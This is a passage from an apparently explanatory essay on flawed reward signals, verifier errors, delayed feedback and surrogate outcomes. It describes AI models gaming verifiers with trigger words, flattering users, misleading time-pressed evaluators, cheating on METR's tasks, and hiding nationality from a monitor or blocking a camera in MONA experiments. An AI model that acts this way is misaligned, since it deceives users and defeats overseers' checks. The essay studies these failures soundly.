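Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 3,000, raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6 and the largest possible gain by only about 25%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true objective. The gain it predicts levels off instead of falling, so the formula can be used to estimate how far optimisation can help, but not how much harm follows.

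In another experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model was trained to answer medical questions using scores from a judge that checked its answers against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the model's score on an independent test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the score was still improving at the last check. Gupta and Joshi report that, among the criteria the weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, with no such trend for the strong judge.

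### Errors that a model can trigger

A model can't trigger random errors, so their effect depends mainly on whether J is above zero, as Rad and colleagues showed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on what the model writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, and built one flaw at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model got right after training. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

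| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "Certainly" as the trigger, the models began their answers with that word and mostly still did the sums properly. Every answer then earned the full reward, so training did not push them to improve. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and followed it with an invented output, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced this habit until it replaced the arithmetic.

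Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the starting model uses the trigger and by the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether answers containing it tend to be right. To calculate this advantage, they adjust each answer's true reward for its group's average and spread, as GRPO does, and average the results over the answers that contain the trigger. They trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger, and describe four of them in detail.

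| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A phrase that correlates with right answers spreads along with them, and accuracy then levels off too early. A phrase that correlates with wrong answers can ruin the model if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, it tends to disappear as the model learns to answer correctly. Gupta and Joshi multiply the phrase's correlation with right answers by its initial frequency, but this product doesn't put the four results in order. Accuracy ended at 2% when the product was −0.017, at 89% when it was −0.008, and at about 70% when it was positive. It is therefore safer to look at correlation and initial frequency separately.

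When the "python" flaw worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends on true rewards, so it doesn't change with how often the flaw works. The trick's average reward is a likelier explanation. If answers with "python" are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about 0.5. That is more than the 0.2 an untrained model gets from doing the arithmetic, but less than the 0.85 it can get after practice. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell towards zero and began to recover after about 100 steps.

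The verifier's initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, such as those that were too high, halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse accuracy than accepting them on both sides. The "python" flaw did not affect a third model, which never wrote the word. False negatives did much less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

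The main runs all lasted 500 steps (the runs with three-token phrases were shorter), and the perfect verifier took no more time or money than the flawed ones. The experiment therefore measures the damage a verifier's flaws cause, but doesn't test whether a faster or cheaper verifier can be worth using despite them.

A learner can also find flaws in a judge that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's answers became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. High accuracy on ordinary answers does little to protect a judge from being fooled. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that simple tricks such as garbled text easily fooled every judge that writes out its verdict, including those trained specifically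 for judging.

### Weak tests that did little harm

A model can still improve when its training signal is flawed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Half the runs based the reward on the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other half used a newer set of about 105 tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Both groups improved on new problems, and the group with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 points ahead, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.75 points on that gap.

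Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the new tests, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so overly strict tests can't fully explain the extra reward. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and they didn't become more common during training, even in runs twice as long. A wrong program that passes three tests on one problem is usually no use on the next, so the model probably had no general trick to learn comparable to the word "python".

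Both groups trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison between the two sets of tests is fair. Using about 34 times as many tests per problem made almost no difference. The result covers only small models and short problems, and a more capable model might find a trick that works on many problems.

### Why the training record can't expose the errors

In Zhang's experiment, the second set of tests revealed the false positives, but most developers have only the verdicts they train on. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked what developers can learn from those verdicts. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training with a verifier.) They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones.

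Reward can rise while the learner produces fewer correct answers. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Accepted answers that are correct then fall from 45% to 42% of all answers. The increase in wrong answers can reinforce itself, because they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

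The training record alone can't show whether the fast signal is making errors. Suppose two clients give a developer the same tests for a sorting program. One will only sort positive numbers, but the other also needs to sort negative ones, which the tests don't cover. A program that fails on negative numbers is right only for the first client, yet in both cases it passes the same tests, earns the same reward and changes the model in the same way. Everything in the training record, including the answers, verdicts and updates, therefore has the same probability in both cases. An alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often whether there are errors or not.

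Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing right answers, because a correction that helps one client may harm the other.

These are limits on what anyone can guarantee without outside knowledge. A person who sees 94% of a model's answers turn into "Thought Process:" can tell that something is wrong, but only because they know what an answer should look like. A general solution requires separate information about correctness, such as from audits.

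Similar errors can distort tests of finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400).

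METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while any cheating METR missed would make even the lowest estimate too high. METR had to examine what the model did to find the cheating, because the pass marks alone would not have shown it.

### Stopping early, staying close and combining rewards

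Early stopping limits how far a learner can pursue a proxy, often with little loss of true performance. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, the true score achieves 75% of its largest gain at a quarter of the KL divergence where it peaks. If it peaked when choosing the best of 1,100 answers, choosing the best of 11 would provide three quarters of the improvement. However, the proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer needs some measure of the true objective to know when to stop. The right moment also depends on the judge. Stopping at step 200 would have lost part of the improvement from the strong medical judge. Early stopping doesn't help when a run levels off because every answer already earns full reward.

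A KL penalty for drifting from the starting model can keep rare exploits rare. If the penalty's strength is λ, the best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. If an exploit and a right answer both earn 1, their relative frequency stays the same. If the exploit earns 2, its frequency relative to the right answer grows by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 55 at λ = 0.25 and 22,000 at λ = 0.1. An exploit that started out a thousandth as common as the right answer would therefore remain less common at λ = 0.25 but become far more common at λ = 0.1. However, a strong penalty also limits how much training can increase the frequency of right answers.

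In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It limited the drift but didn't improve the true score at any given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Moya and colleagues' proof also covers such penalties, which add no information about correctness.

Combining several reward models or judges helps if they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which this reduced overoptimisation. But judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. By the formula for correlated readings, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors, and no number of similar judges would provide more information than 2.3 independent ones. Training would also favour any answer that all the judges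 overrate. Gupta and Joshi found methods designed for such correlated judges, but no tests of those methods in training.

Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another similar judge. In *Gaia2*, one added check on style stopped the agent from earning rewards with meaningless code. Such a check blocks only the exploits that somebody has already found. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained judges on the strings that had fooled them. This prevented every collapse those false positives had caused, but a new search found strings that still fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

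## Should people judge at once, or after reflection and results?

Human judges also make errors that a model can exploit, and the errors they make depend partly on when they judge. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and buys the one it recommends. A thumbs-up at the end of the chat is an immediate reaction. An expert who checks the chat against the product sheets the next day gives a considered judgement, but without knowing how the purchase turned out. A rating from the customer after a week of watching the television is a judgement in hindsight.

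### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Part of the cause was a new reward signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, according to OpenAI's explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

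A hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though it scores lower on the main signal.

In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also had slower checks, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that its evaluations before the release missed the sycophancy. OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style and hadn't told them to look for flattery. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but users in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released it.

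After reflection, the testers gave only a faint warning, and the company trusted the A/B tests more. But users who enjoy flattery will probably prefer a flattering model in an A/B test for the same reason they give it a thumbs-up, and adding more users wouldn't correct that bias. Because the episode wasn't a controlled comparison, it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings alone.

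People checking answers in a hurry can have a similar problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave evaluators limited time to judge a model's answers. After the model was trained on human feedback, the evaluators approved more of its answers, although the model wasn't correct more often.

### Judging after simulated results

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback improves when the judge sees the consequences first. They trained chatbots to advise customers in a shop, recommend restaurants and suggest online courses. In the shop, each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The chatbot had a table of three products' features that the customer couldn't see.

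A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and reported which service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it reported this preference without learning anything more about the products. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought had the feature. Simulated purchases take far less time than real ones, so the chatbot could learn from results without a long wait.

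The researchers measured the true objective by what the customer bought. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1. The table gives average results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. DPO trains a model directly on the preferences, and PPO trains it with a reward model.

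| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. They were still almost perfectly satisfied. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none had it.

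Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B in an online study of 200 people. Participants made imaginary purchases and rated the chatbot straight away. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone then rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
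|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

Hindsight helps here because the chatbot can influence what a customer expects but not the product itself. A false claim about a television raises the customer's hopes, but the simulated television still has the wrong resolution. The simulation can therefore be fairly inaccurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. When the small chatbot's own model simulated outcomes in place of the large model, PPO still reached a utility of 0.12.

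They also calculated how much of the future a judge needs to see. If the judge sees N steps of the consequences, the difference in total utility between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × w/(1 − γ),

where w is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, total utility can vary by 10. The largest possible error is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. The need for a long wait therefore depends on how much the distant future matters to the person.

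People who judge after seeing the results can correct only the mistakes those results reveal. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight said only a $950 model was suitable, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer got the right racks and never learned about the cheaper machine, so the purchase would have seemed a success. The researchers' measure scored it at 770/950, or 0.81.

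Both kinds of training used 10,000 comparisons per task, so the amount of feedback was equal, but the computation was not, because hindsight also requires simulated outcomes. The experiment also didn't include a considered judgement. An expert with the product table could have spotted the false claims at once, without any purchase or simulation.

### Rewarding steps before their results

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that nobody can train an agent by trial and error on consequences that take 40 years to appear. He argues that the only real option is to base the reward on an overseer's prediction of the consequences and judgement of how good they would be. The overseer could watch an action's short-term effects before judging it, but the overseer's competence would still limit the agent's to some extent.

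Results can also be misleading if the agent can interfere with them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method for such cases. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses an action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. With MONA, training takes account only of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's approval. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards have no effect on the current step, as if γ were 0. The agent can still learn plans with many steps, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

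In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score was the share of tests it passed. The weakness was that a test can be correct but trivial. For instance, the model could test a counting program only on an empty list and then write a program that always returns zero.

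Suppose trivial tests score 0.9 and the program then passes all of them, while thorough tests score 1.0 and the program passes 70%. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.7. With MONA, training on the first step uses only the scores for the tests themselves, 0.9 and 1.0, and so favours the thorough ones. In the experiment, ordinary training led to high rewards but bad programs. The programs produced with MONA earned lower rewards but did better on separate tests that the model hadn't written.

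This depends on the judge having some preference for good tests. Daniel Filan raised the point when he interviewed David Lindner, one of MONA's creators. Lindner agreed that training wouldn't push the model away from trivial tests if they earned the same approval as thorough ones. He thinks the judge slightly preferred thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English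 teacher's identical finances more gloomily. The monitor penalised almost none of this. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

Another experiment based approval on results. A frozen copy of the model completed each application, and the better its final decision was, the more approval the first step earned. The hidden signals came back, because a biased summary led the frozen model to decisions that scored well. Approval based on a forecast of the outcome can therefore recreate the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

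The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole. Each block earned one point and each step subtracted 0.01. The game ended when a camera detected a block going in, but an agent that obstructed the camera's view could push in a second block. This raised its score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some planning distances were long enough for agents to complete the task but too short for them to learn to obstruct the camera.

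These comparisons gave both methods the same rewards, so the difference in results came from how far into the future each method counted rewards. They don't show whether careful human approval is worth the effort, because the approval came from a language model in the first two experiments and from a formula in the third.

### What approval gives up

MONA will nearly always collect less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. If the reward is accurate, this is a loss. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because winning is a perfectly accurate reward in Go. An overseer who didn't see the point of the move would not have approved of it.

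Filan doubts that this example is as clear as it seems, since expert commentators found the move unusual but didn't dismiss it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects that approval could produce systems well above human level, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written. The three experiments can't settle this because they all used flawed rewards, which gave MONA an advantage.

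MONA also removes a correction that later rewards can provide. In the earlier example, the failed tests cancelled the reward for the false progress report. With MONA, that later loss wouldn't count against the report, so the overseer would have to recognise the lie immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step, including flattery. In January 2025 they advised against using it for current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

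### Does approval remove the incentive to manipulate?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had objected to training of this kind in 2020. He argued that it makes supervision much harder. The developers of AlphaGo only had to recognise a win, and he thinks that having to judge every move would have delayed them by years or decades. He also argued that it brings no clear gain in safety, because any approval score corresponds to an ordinary reward. If M(s, a) is the approval for an action and s′ is the state it leads to, the reward is

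M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Suppose an action has an approval of 9, the best next action has an approval of 10, and γ is 0.9. The corresponding reward is 9 − 9 = 0. An ordinary learner then values the action at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as its approval. The two kinds of training therefore favour the same behaviour, and an agent that is good at long-term planning could do well under either.

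Ngo describes an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined propaganda persuades the supervisor, they will rate the first paragraph more highly. A supervisor who can't predict the book in that much detail can't be persuaded this way, but also can't reward plans that depend on details. Someone supervising a rocket's construction, for instance, has to know months ahead which bolts it will need.

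Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that training on one step at a time doesn't stop an agent from thinking further ahead. But he argued that small mistakes in approval are much less dangerous than small mistakes in a reward. A program playing a boat-racing game once went round in circles to collect points. Shah thought a person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that a person watching that closely could also have given the circling a low reward. They came to think they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

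Filan put Ngo's objection to Lindner, who conceded that the best policy under MONA might still manipulate the overseer. Lindner thinks training is unlikely to find that policy, because each preparatory step would have to look good in its own right. They agreed that the danger is an overseer who foresees that a plan will score well but doesn't foresee the bad means by which it will do so. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the plan for it, and one who foresees both the score and the means will reject the plan. A prediction market could be in the dangerous position, since traders who noticed the hidden nationality signals would just bet on a high score.

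The experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo on one point: the better approval predicts the measured reward, the more of that reward's errors it passes on. MONA is therefore useful only if the overseer's judgement and the measured results go wrong in different ways. The experiments show that this can happen, but the two with language models had only two steps each, and neither included an agent that could outwit its overseer over a long project.

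### Can developers select for good long-term results?

Ngo and Christiano have also debated how much slow results shape the systems that people build. Christiano separates the feedback that trains an agent from the feedback that developers use to decide whether to release it. In his example, developers try several approaches, training agents on evaluations after one week and keeping those that do well after one year, but they care about the next hundred years. Christiano sees a significant chance that the chosen system would work for a year but not indefinitely, since looking successful to people is different from being successful.

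Ngo answered that trial and error over a year is too slow to have much influence. If a developer tests eight systems for a year and keeps the best, the choice provides at most three bits of information. Choosing among eight every week would provide up to 156 bits a year. He therefore thinks that most improvement comes from deliberate design and quick experiments. If an agent trained on one-week evaluations still behaves well after a year, either its designers found a sound method or it is deceiving them. He is fairly optimistic about the first, because an agent receives instructions from people throughout training and will probably learn to follow them before it is any good at deceiving anyone.

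Neither of them tested these claims. But if Ngo is right about the numbers, a year-long evaluation can reject a bad system but can do little to teach a good one. (Training a quick model to imitate a slow judge is one way to get more use out of slow feedback.)

### Thinking longer and waiting longer

Thinking longer and waiting for results both slow feedback down, but they fix different errors. A person who takes time to check an answer can notice flattery, a false progress report or a gap in an argument. Thinking can't reveal facts the person has no access to, such as how reliable a new television will be. Results can, but they also depend on luck. Suppose a careful plan succeeds 80% of the time and a reckless one 60%. If each is tried once, the careful plan does better 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and the two tie 56% of the time. The reckless plan does better the other 12% of the time (0.2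 × 0.6), so a judge who considers only these results will sometimes reward recklessness.

*RLHS* and *MONA* deal with different kinds of influence, which is why their advice seems opposite. The shop's chatbot could change what customers expected but not the televisions, so it was better to wait for the results. It was better to judge the programming model's tests before seeing the results, because those tests would later measure the model's own success. An agent that can influence both its judge and the results needs a check that it can't influence, such as tests someone else wrote.

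## What do organisations do when results take years?

Liang and colleagues could simulate a customer's purchase, but nobody can reliably simulate ten years of a career or an illness. Organisations that can't wait usually rely on an early proxy, which medical researchers call a surrogate outcome. A surrogate can fully replace the later result only if the treatment affects that result only through the surrogate.

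Suppose a city offers unemployed people a training course and wants to know how it affects their earnings ten years later. The city could use employment in the first year as a surrogate. If the course helps people only by getting them into work sooner, the city can estimate the long-term effect from first-year employment. If it also gives them a certificate that helps with promotion years later, that estimate will leave out part of the benefit.

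### Forecasting a long-term effect

In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining short-term outcomes into one forecast, the surrogate index. The city would need old records that follow people for ten years, and a one-year experiment that offers the course to people at random. It would use the records to calculate the average later earnings of people with each first-year result, and the experiment to count how many people in each group had each result.

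| First year | Later earnings in old records | Course group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked all year | $45,000 | 50% | 40% |
| Worked part of the year | $35,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Didn't work | $20,000 | 20% | 30% |

The city then forecasts each participant's later earnings using the figure that matches their first year, and averages the forecasts within each group. The averages are $37,000 with the course and $34,500 without it, so the city estimates that the course raises earnings after ten years by $2,500 a year. If the city had many short-term measures and details of people's backgrounds, it would use a regression to make the forecasts.

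*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that who gets the course depends only on chance and on background the city has recorded. The second, surrogacy, is that once the city knows someone's background and first-year results, knowing whether they took the course doesn't improve the forecast of their later earnings. Mann and colleagues' ebook shop relied on much the same assumption. The third, comparability, is that first-year results predict later earnings as well now as they did in the old records, which might not hold in a long recession.

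The city can also misjudge a course because of something it hasn't recorded, such as motivation. Motivated people may be more likely both to work in the first year and to earn more later. Using the old records, the city would then attribute some of the effect of motivation to the first-year job, and it would overestimate the benefit of a course that only placed people in jobs.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked a surrogate index against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the index gave estimates of the treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Choosing whom to target by maximising the index detectably beat the existing policy, while maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not. When surrogacy holds, the index can give more precise estimates than actual long-term revenue, because it leaves out variation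 in later revenue unrelated to the treatment.

### Two weeks of data at Netflix

The largest public test of the method comes from the video service Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 200 experiments on personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test versions in all. They asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. Their index predicted each user's daily average over 63 days from the same measure on the first 14:

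β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄,

where Yₜ is the user's result on day t. They estimated the weights β either from the same users' behaviour before the test or from a similar test.

For each version, they recorded whether the index and the 63-day result showed a statistically significant improvement, a significant decline or neither. They report that the two agreed about 95% of the time. But they also report that 79% of the 63-day results and 86.5% of the index results weren't significant, which would allow agreement of at most 92.5%. Either figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that never found a significant difference would have agreed with the 63-day result 79% of the time.

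The figures for launches are more useful, and they show that the index's main fault was missing improvements. Suppose Netflix launches every version that shows a significant improvement. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% also showed a significant improvement at 63 days. For every 100 versions that did so at 63 days, the index would have launched only 65, along with about 17 others. None of those others did significant harm at 63 days.

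This check wasn't fully independent, because the first 14 days count towards the 63-day average and both measures come from the same users. A test group that happened to contain unusually keen users would score well on both measures.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements, while cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This compares the two approaches over equal time, but it is a calculation rather than the result of a trial. Like the case for many small tests, it assumes that extra experiments require almost no resources and that gains add up. It also assumes the additional ideas are as good as the current ones.

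Predicting a measure from its own early values doesn't suit every business. In *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, participants name several exceptions. Travel bookings are so infrequent that a firm needs other signs of a customer's intentions. Early revenue can be a poor guide where a platform can earn more now in ways that make people use it less. New products and radical changes are also difficult, probably because the old relationship between early and late results may no longer hold.

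### Learning from past experiments

A measure can predict which users will stay without showing which changes would make them stay. Users who watch many trailers may be keen subscribers, but playing trailers automatically would raise the number watched without making anyone keener. Organisations can use past experiments to identify such misleading measures, because the results show how each change affected both the short-term measures and the long-term result.

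*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a method for using past experiments to weight a combination of short-term measures. Netflix also built a new proxy from past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares it with the old proxy on 123 earlier tests, chosen for their similarity to the tests it would have to judge. The estimated total long-term gain was larger when the new proxy was used to decide what to launch, and Netflix has since computed it for 257 tests. The comparison is fair because both proxies used the same experiments, but it covers only two fast signals, so it doesn't show how much either loses compared with waiting for long-term results.

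### When the surrogate improves and patients die

Patients who have many extra heartbeats (premature ventricular complexes) after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death. Drugs that suppress these beats therefore looked likely to save lives, and a portable monitor can quickly show whether the extra beats have stopped. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, also counted deaths.

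*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports the results of the trial, in which 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. All of them had had a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, after patients had taken part for an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely as those on the placebo to die from a disturbed heart rhythm (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times as likely to die from any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

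The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also cause fatal rhythms, a second route from treatment to death that violated the surrogacy assumption. As with the baker's cakes, more measurements wouldn't have helped. A follow-up trial, CAST II, tested a third drug, moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the trial ended in 1992 after moricizine also increased deaths.

Flecainide had been on the US market for four years when CAST revealed the danger in 1989, although regulators had approved it for a different rhythm disorder from the one CAST studied. Collecting the slow signal took less than a year of follow-up per patient once somebody ran the trial. Doctors can also rely too much on a slow result. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly applied CAST's findings to heart conditions the trial hadn't studied.

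Regulators approve some drugs on surrogate outcomes and ask for later trials to confirm the benefit, because if a drug works, patients die while waiting for it. To judge whether this saves lives overall, a regulator needs to know how often later trials confirm the benefit and how quickly they finish. Suppose a surrogate allows a decision two years sooner, a good drug saves 100 lives a year and a bad one causes 300 deaths a year. If the later trial takes those two years to show that a drug is bad, early approval saves lives overall when more than 75% of the drugs are good. If the trial takes four years, perhaps because patients who can already get the drug have little reason to join, more than about 86% must be good.

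### Paying people for what is easy to measure

Unlike a drug, a worker whose pay depends on a surrogate can try to improve it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because most jobs involve several tasks and a reward for one draws attention away from the others. A factory worker paid by the piece, for example, may neglect the machine. The output appears the same day, but the damage may not show for years.

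In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to give each task, and the firm pays a fixed wage plus a share of measured performance. A small version shows how the best bonus depends on both tasks. Let t₁ be the change in effort on production and t₂ the change in care for the machine, compared with what the worker would do for a fixed wage. Suppose these changes cost the worker

½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂,

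where c, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly the tasks compete for attention. If the firm pays a bonus of α per unit of output and can't measure care, the worker does best with

t₁ = α/(1 − c²) and t₂ = −cα/(1 − c²).

Any bonus therefore reduces care, unless c is zero. If effort is worth b₁ per unit to the firm in production and b₂ in care, the best bonus is

α = (b₁ − c·b₂) / [1 + rσ²(1 − c²)].

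Here σ² is the noise in the measure of output and r is the worker's dislike of risk. Noise makes pay unpredictable, and the firm has to compensate the worker for that.

Suppose the firm measures output exactly and b₁ is 1. If the tasks don't compete, the best bonus is 1, the full value of the extra output. If c is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5 when care is also worth 1, and zero when care is worth 2. In that last case the firm should pay a fixed wage even though it measures output exactly, but a usable measure of care could change that.

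Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the argument to paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop work on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what the tests cover. In the model, the critics can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money. In an extreme case from 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

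In the model, a firm can also do better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. This works only if the tasks can be separated. A school could hire one teacher for arithmetic drills and another for essays, but a driver can't leave care of the lorry to a colleague while driving it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite several facts that fit the theory. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff when some of the work is hard to measure, and use independent agents otherwise. Franchise owners have strong incentives to perform, while managers of identical company-owned shops may receive no incentive pay. These patterns could have other causes, and they don't show how quick and slow measures compare at equal cost.

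### How managers handle delay

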